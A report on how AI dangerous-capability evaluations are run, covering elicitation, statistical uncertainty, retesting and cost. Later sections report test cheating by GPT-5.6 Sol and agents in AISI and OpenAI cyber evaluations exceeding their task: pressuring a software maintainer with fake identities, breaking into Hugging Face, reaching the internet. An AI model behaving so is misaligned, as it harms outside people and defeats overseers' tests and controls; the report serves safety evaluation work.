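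Further training is a harder problem because it can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal an old one. The password experiments suggest one way to tell the difference. If a few examples produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the ability already, since a few examples can't teach much. If the improvement takes thousands of examples, the evaluators may have created the ability. Evaluators could also give a weaker model the same training and see whether it improves as much. But a newly taught ability still matters if attackers could do the same training, as they could with a model whose weights anyone can download.

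The test environment can also inflate a result. For example, the lack of defenders in The Last Ones may have raised models' scores. The institute plans to add active monitoring and other defences, partly because undefended networks will soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models.

CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes whether a model can provide certain information from whether that information would help a malicious person. Stronger elicitation helps answer only the first question. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, even models without the usual filters did not raise the completion rate.

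More elaborate elicitation also makes results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluations, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a whole system adds many more sources of variation. If a model succeeds only with one carefully tuned scaffold, evaluators should report the result with and without it to show how much the scaffold contributed.

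### When can an evaluator stop?

OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. This is logically correct, since someone may always elicit more capability from the model later.

But if evaluators applied this rule without limit, they could never conclude that a model is safe enough to release. In practice, when a model keeps failing, they have to judge whether the remaining gap is large enough to matter for a particular attacker.

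One sign that evaluators can stop is that a larger budget no longer improves the model's results. The institute now tests leading models at several budgets and looks for what it calls a minimum informative budget. It treats a result as meaningful only once extra computing no longer lets the model do more. This is clearly better than choosing one budget in advance, but a model can also stop improving because its scaffold is poor. Evaluators should therefore try a different scaffold and read the transcripts before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

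Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at each of three budgets:

| Cost of each attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 1 | $20 |
| $5 | 8 | $12.50 |
| $20 | 9 | About $44 |

The cost per success is lowest at $5, and most spending beyond that goes to attempts that would fail anyway. Stopping there is sensible if the evaluator wants to know what an attack would cost. But the model succeeded more often at $20, and an attacker who expects to steal millions would gladly pay $44. For severe harms, the attacker's likely budget is a better guide to how much to spend on testing than the lowest cost per success. That budget will also buy more as tokens get cheaper.

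Evaluators can also check their own skill by trying to recover an ability that colleagues have hidden in a test model. If they can't recover it, their failure to find a dangerous ability in a new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

Since some of the gap will always remain, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting thresholds with a safety buffer. The buffer allows for weak elicitation and later advances, and can give a developer some months of warning. Its size should depend on how much effort the evaluators have made. In the institute's illustration, a developer with a threshold of 25% would find the model far below it at 2 million tokens and above it at 50 million. A buffer of five or ten percentage points would not have prevented the developer from wrongly concluding, from the 2-million-token test, that the model was below the threshold. The developer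 would have needed a much larger buffer or a larger test budget.

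## How many runs does a finding need?

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it almost never does may take hundreds of failed attempts. Comparing two models usually takes dozens of runs of each. For a claim about a whole field, such as hacking, evaluators usually learn more by adding tasks than by repeating the ones they have.

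### The chance of missing a capability

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on every attempt, and no attempt affects the next. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k runs is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 30%, ten runs miss the capability only about 3% of the time. Lower success rates require many more runs:

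| True success rate | Chance that one run misses it | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

Evaluators don't know the success rate p, so they have to infer it from the results. If a model fails all ten runs, they can calculate the highest p that would still give ten straight failures at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives about 26%, so ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. With more runs and still no successes, this upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, which is about 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300.

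Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often the attacker can try. Suppose an attacker can make 20 attempts, and evaluators want to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 10%. The success rate per attempt must be below about 0.53%, and showing this would take 569 runs without a success, or about 28 for each attempt the attacker can make. Even this may be too few if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

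Evaluators can learn more from each failed run by recording how far the model got. Ten runs that all stop at step 2 of 32 are more reassuring than ten that all stop at step 31, although both count as zero successes in ten.

### Three in ten and six in ten

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an early checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six of ten for a newer checkpoint. The success rate seems to have doubled, but both rates are very uncertain because each is based on only ten runs.

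An exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with a result. At 95% confidence, it runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten runs, and from about 26% to 88% for six. These intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly.

Fisher's exact test does this by starting from the total of nine successes in 20 runs. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. This 37% is the test's p-value, which is different from the success probability p. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%.

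Fisher's test is cautious with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian comparison instead, which starts with probabilities for the possible success rates and updates them using the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the two results give about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, which leaves about a one in ten chance that it did not improve.

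The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, whereas the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. Together, the results make an improvement fairly likely. They don't show that the newer checkpoint is twice as good, and the 30-point difference is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how fast models are improving. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

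Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, but its three successes in ten runs do not differ significantly from Claude Opus 4.6's zero in ten (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). The average number of steps completed, 22 against 16, reflects every run, including the failures. For four older models, the institute made only five attempts with the full token budget, and zero successes in five is consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%.

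The institute's graphs shade the area around each model's average, from its worst run to its best. This band does not show how precisely the institute has measured the average, because it tends to widen as evaluators add runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

### Error bars for small tests

Developers have often published test scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and that evaluators should analyse them as such. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. He recommends reporting the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true value because of chance. For n independent pass-or-fail questions and a score s, it is:

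√(s(1 − s) / n)

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

Many tests for dangerous capabilities are too small for the usual 95% interval to work well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 results from models whose true success rates they knew, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the usual interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every question, the formula for this interval gives a standard error of zero, as though it were certain that the model could never succeed.

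Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works much better with small samples. Exact intervals are safe but usually wider than necessary. For ten runs, the methods give these 95% intervals:

| Successes in ten runs | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
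| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The upper limit for zero successes is 31% here instead of 26% because these intervals allow for error in both directions.

Some researchers would not calculate statistics from so few results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid a fixed cutoff. For dangerous capabilities, reporting a wide interval seems more useful than reporting nothing, since three genuine successes in ten prove that the model has the capability, even though they give only a rough estimate of its success rate.

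Evaluators can decide the number of runs as they go, but they need a rule for stopping. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding runs until the interval reaches a width chosen beforehand. Stopping as soon as the model succeeds would bias the estimate upward. If the model's true success rate is 30%, evaluators who stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts will report 52% on average.

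### More runs or more tasks?

Ten runs on one simulated network are evidence about that network. If the claim is about company networks in general, the evaluators have tested only one example, however many times they repeat the test.

A score on a test suite is uncertain for two reasons. The model may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, and a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. Miller separates the two. For n independent tasks with K runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is:

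(variance between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In Miller's example, the model's success rates on the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Test design | Total attempts | Standard error |
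| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 tasks, four runs each | 120 | 6.5 points |
| 30 tasks, ten runs each | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 120 tasks, one run each | 120 | 4.6 points |

With 30 tasks, no number of runs could bring the standard error below 5.3 points. Evaluators who treated the 300 attempts in the third row as independent would report a standard error of 2.9 points, half the correct figure.

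Repeated runs are still useful because an average can hide important differences between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Ten runs per task would solve about half the tasks, but applying the formula for repeated attempts to the model's 30% average would give an estimate of nearly all of them. Evaluators should therefore calculate the chance of success separately for each task before averaging.

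Evaluators can reduce the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this unless they want to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. Lowering it can change the average score and increase the variation between tasks, which further runs can't reduce. It may also make the test less like an attack, since an attacker can use whatever temperature works best.

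Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same tasks and analysing the difference in their scores on each task, because part of the effect of task difficulty cancels out. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference between the models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends weighing statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) against cost when choosing how many tasks and runs to use. It doesn't set a minimum for either.

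### When tasks resemble one another

Adding tasks helps less if the new ones resemble the old. Ten hacking challenges that all depend on the same type of software flaw may show little more than whether the model can exploit that flaw. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If n tasks come in groups of m, they are worth about as much as this number of independent tasks:

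n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, 100 tasks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 18 independent ones.

DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The test's 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the number of templates affects the variation in scores on a mathematics benchmark that turns each template into many similar problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, scores typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between samples. With only ten templates, they varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

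The effect was smaller for software tasks. Forty tasks from two code repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu also found that the standard corrections fail when a sample has very few groups, because it then shows little about how groups differ. He instead estimates the similarity from earlier systems' results. With results from ten earlier systems, he could predict the extra variation for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

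Sometimes nobody knows which tasks belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups questions by text similarity and finds that accounting for these groups can change which model appears better.

Another approach is to model the whole structure of the test at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the AI Security Institute, does this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat runs as belonging to tasks and tasks as belonging to larger groups. The estimate for each task also draws on the results for other tasks, which is called partial pooling. For example, if an AI model succeeds in both of its runs on a task but sometimes fails on similar tasks, its estimated success rate on that task will be below 100%.

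*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tests this approach and finds that methods that ignore the structure can suggest false differences between models. But *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neither Miller's method nor HiBayES explicitly models how people will use the system. A narrow interval therefore applies to tasks like those in the test, which may differ from the ones an attacker would choose.

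The institute faces this problem with its longest hacking tasks. When it estimates how long a task models can complete, it randomly resamples both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times to see how much the estimate changes. But only six tasks in the suite would take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so more runs on them would add almost no information. Even if the six were a random sample of long hacking tasks, the result would be compatible with a model that can solve anywhere from 61% to 100% of such tasks. The institute needs more long tasks to narrow that range.

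### Does an inconsistent model pose less danger?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently AI agents perform. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. They use "reliability" to describe the agent, including whether it gets the same result each time, whereas an evaluator who calls a test reliable is describing the measurement.

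One study measured consistency with (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on a task, and averaged it across tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 30% of the time scores 0.16. All the models tested were only modestly consistent, and newer ones weren't reliably more consistent than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

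Five runs tend to make a model look slightly too consistent. A model that succeeds half the time can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, so its average consistency score would be 0.2 instead of 0. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and did not test attacks.

A model's inconsistency matters less to an attacker than to an ordinary user. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. A model with a 60% success rate has a pass@5 of 99% but a pass^5 of only 8%. A company that relies on the model to handle customers' refunds needs something close to pass^k. Pass@k is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed.

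Inconsistency can still limit a long attack. If each of 32 steps works 97% of the time and the model can't retry any of them, the attack succeeds 38% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. A small improvement that would be hard to detect on single-step tasks could therefore almost double the attack's success rate.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that evaluators are unlikely to see them in a test of ordinary size. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If people send the model a million requests after release, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%.

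*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. The method estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is how likely the request is to produce the dangerous behaviour. Two requests may both be refused in a test even though one would get a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

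The researchers look at how the highest probabilities rise as they examine more requests. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 typically has a one in 100 million chance of working, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will work about once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in ten. In practice, the researchers fit this kind of trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

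They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. In one comparison, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful text or keyword, which is easier to calculate than whether a full answer would be useful.

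The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption could easily fail, because attackers change their requests when the first ones don't work, and may invent a technique the evaluators never tried. The forecast could then be much too low. A forecast based on only ten values can also change considerably with a different sample of requests. The method is therefore better for estimating what will happen when many people send requests of a known kind than for estimating the most a skilled attacker could achieve.

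### An error that more runs can't remove

Repeating a test doesn't remove bias, so it can make evaluators more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a model would succeed 40% of the time with good tools, but a fault in the scaffold lowers its success rate to 25%. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval would be wide enough to include 40%, but with 1,000 it would span only about 22% to 28%.

METR (2026) ran into this kind of problem in June while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

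GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Its estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

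| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each of these choices can introduce bias. Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success makes the estimate too high if the model couldn't. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in the scoring rule, so more runs could have narrowed the interval under each rule and still left the estimates very different.

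METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

To get a better measurement, evaluators would first have to fix the bugs that made cheating possible and state more clearly what each task forbids. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Additional runs would then be more informative because fewer results would depend on how the evaluators scored cheating.

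## When must a model be evaluated again, and at what cost?

Evaluators need to test a model again when a change to the model, its tools, its users or the available attack methods puts the old result in doubt. They can't repeat every test after every change, because testing takes money, staff and time. Testing also carries risks, since some AI agents targeted real people and organisations during tests in 2026. Developers and governments therefore need rules for when to test again and how thoroughly.

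### What makes a result expire?

An evaluation result applies only to the model version and conditions tested. In 2024, AISI gave several reasons to test again, including changes to the system, new tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and outside advances in elicitation. An advance in elicitation can make a result out of date even if the model hasn't changed. For example, Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled the best speedup that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on a piece of code.

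Developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them, as The Decoder notes, so evaluators may face many small changes instead of a few large ones. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can also train it further, and a test of the published version can't cover every version they make. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not remain so after fine-tuning.

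New attack methods mainly affect tests of safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It worked against the best-defended systems. A developer whose safeguards had passed earlier tests would need to test them again with the new technique.

Wider access can also make a result out of date. A very rare dangerous answer may never appear while 50 organisations are trying a model, but it probably will after a public release. A test can also stop being informative once models score near the maximum on it.

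A capability finding can remain correct but no longer support the decision a developer based on it. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models had cyber skills similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that restricts a model because few people have access to such abilities may need to review that reason within months.

### What do the current rules require?

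Early policies set fixed intervals. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It also called for tests every three months to catch other advances. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after every doubling of effective computing power. These rules were easy for outsiders to understand, but the computing used in training doesn't reflect improvements from a new scaffold or a larger token budget.

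Under newer rules, re-evaluation depends more on changes in capability, access or evidence, although some rules still include regular deadlines. The main newer rules are the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the staged reviews that OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

| Rule | What prompts a new assessment |
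| --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | A change that seriously weakens the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. Developers also update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic's policy | A model significantly more capable than those already assessed. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months |
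| OpenAI's framework | A model that may reach a capability threshold, or new evidence that casts doubt on an earlier assessment |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | A move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release |

Anthropic's approach avoids repeating work when a new model is weaker than one already assessed, as with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it depends on Anthropic correctly judging which model is more capable.

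OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. OpenAI therefore has to test models during development to apply the Critical threshold in time. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

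The November post describes three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sealed environments with no live internet access. In the internal stage, employees use them for practical work. In the external stage, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says employees can let a model use more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. Good behaviour in a sealed environment is weak evidence of how a model will behave with that access, so it makes sense to review the model again even if nobody has retrained it.

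These rules leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about the stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how its practices match EU and Californian rules, says that risk assessment "may" take place during development and after deployment. Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it in most of the twelve company frameworks they reviewed. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

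These details matter more under California law because a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it breaks its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a test every three months is easier to hold to account than one that promises tests "as appropriate", so the law could encourage developers to promise less.

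### Why did testing move into training and internal use?

Testing a model just before release makes sense if the main danger comes from public use, but a model can also cause harm while its developer is training, testing or using it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that release is therefore no longer the important barrier. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now want outside testing during training.

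OpenAI found evidence for this view when a few of its employees used a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Internal use had served as a kind of open-ended test, but the model was already doing real work at the time. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

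AISI took up the problem on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will help to develop them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the post as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI had experienced such a gap itself that summer, and its *Incident Report* (2026) concluded that harm can come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who deliberately misuse public models.

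Two weeks before AISI's post, OpenAI published its own guidelines for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends records that agents can't alter and monitoring that can automatically pause a training run. OpenAI also wants to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It calls them an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to predict.

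Developers can use tests during training to decide whether to stop a dangerous run, but a model that fails a hacking task halfway through training may pass it a week later. They therefore still need to test the finished model before release.

### Tests that reached real people and systems

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, with 122 runs in total. The agents had internet access and were running without the developers' cyber safeguards.

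AISI found that agents had taken 19 actions outside their task in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

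Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The runs were also not fully independent, because agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

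AISI stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It had no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran. It had judged that the risk of giving agents internet access was acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it did not review this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Evaluators therefore need to reassess whether a test is still safe to run, as well as reassessing its result.

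AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the people they had contacted. It also began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. By 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had reassessed the design of its evaluations, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default. AISI also said it would check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

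Anthropic and OpenAI had similar incidents. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic discovered its three cases of unauthorised access by reviewing more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs. That is about one case in 47,000 runs, so a check of a few hundred runs would probably have missed them all. Johnson reported in CyberScoop that the testing company Irregular had added safeguards to a test environment where other labs had also had incidents.

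In July, agents in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused many research workloads that could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff must now pause the activity behind a serious suspected breach if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

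OpenAI later replayed the July activity to test its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it designed the system, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

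On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It has also built a control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

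### When can testing restart?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order tells US federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov explains.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary cyberattack, in which someone attacks the system, because the AI system is itself the source of the problem. If an outsider tricks an agent into doing harm, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed.

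After an incident, operators should preserve the evidence, shut down the agent and pause similar ones. Before restarting them, they should rebuild the environment from trusted copies, check that the monitoring and shutdown controls work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. They should then record the remaining risk and why they accepted it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should allow tests to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

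A single risk assessment can cover several runs, so evaluators don't need new approval for each of ten attempts at the same task. But AISI's incident shows why they should reconsider the assessment when they add a more capable model, even if the task is the same.

### What does repeated testing cost?

Computing is often the easiest cost to estimate. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000. Running the same suite on 50 saved versions of a model would cost $500,000, not including pay for people to read the transcripts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

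New test material can be expensive too. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a developer wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to compete with governments to buy it. One developer suggested letting its model search the open internet for flaws instead, which would save money but move some of the risk from the evaluators to the owners of the software.

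Evaluators also need skilled staff, and government bodies' resources vary widely. AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Incidents add to the work. AISI had to review all 122 runs, and several of its teams then worked on the security changes.

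Testers are often limited more by time than by money. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model before release instead of weeks. They may also have to share one connection that limits how many requests they can send, so they can't finish a large test even if they can pay for it. They can retest a model after release only if the developer continues to give them access.

Developers also lose time. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a developer should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than a fixed delay, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Her approach suits testing better, because a fixed delay can end before evaluators have an answer.

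Each test also raises the risk of contamination, because developers may see the questions when evaluators send them to a model. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Agents can also expose test content. In AISI's incident, one agent left public instructions that later agents used. Evaluators can reserve some tasks for rare, important tests, but this leaves fewer for routine ones.

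### Frequent light tests or rare deep ones?

In-depth tests provide better evidence, but they take too long when models change every few weeks. The laboratory trial with 153 novices lasted eight weeks, and two newer models came out before it ended. In AISI's tests with large token budgets, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every 40 to 50 days. If that pace continued and a developer tested its newest model in depth every six months, the length would double about four times between tests.

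Light tests can show quickly that something has changed, but they are poor at showing that a model is safe. Evaluators can use screening, which means running a light test after every change and a full evaluation when the light test gives a worrying result.

Suppose a developer updates a model 24 times a year, and three of those updates greatly increase a dangerous capability. A light test costs $10,000 and flags 90% of the dangerous updates and 10% of the others. A full evaluation costs $500,000 and, we assume for simplicity, is always accurate.

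| Plan | Full evaluations a year | Yearly cost | Dangerous updates found at once, out of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full evaluation of every update | 24 | $12 million | 3 |
| Full evaluation every six months | 2 | $1 million | 0.25 on average |
| Light test of every update, and full evaluation if flagged | 4.8 on average | $2.64 million | 2.7 on average |

Screening finds most of the dangerous updates for less than a quarter of the cost of evaluating every update in full. But if its errors are independent, it still has a 27% chance of missing at least one of the three dangerous updates in a year (1 − 0.9³). Adding two scheduled full evaluations would raise the cost to about $3.6 million and limit how long a missed capability could go unnoticed.

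The EU's Code of Practice combines light and full assessments in a similar way. Developers choose when to run lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full scientific standards. If a test or an incident gives cause for concern, the developer has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment. OpenAI's framework also supplements frequent automated tests with in-depth reviews.

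The light test needs to detect progress before a model reaches the dangerous level. On AISI's simulated network, for example, it should count the steps a model completes, because a small token budget would not allow a full takeover. Evaluators can also save money with tools such as AISI's optstop, which adds runs where a result is uncertain and stops when the result is precise enough.

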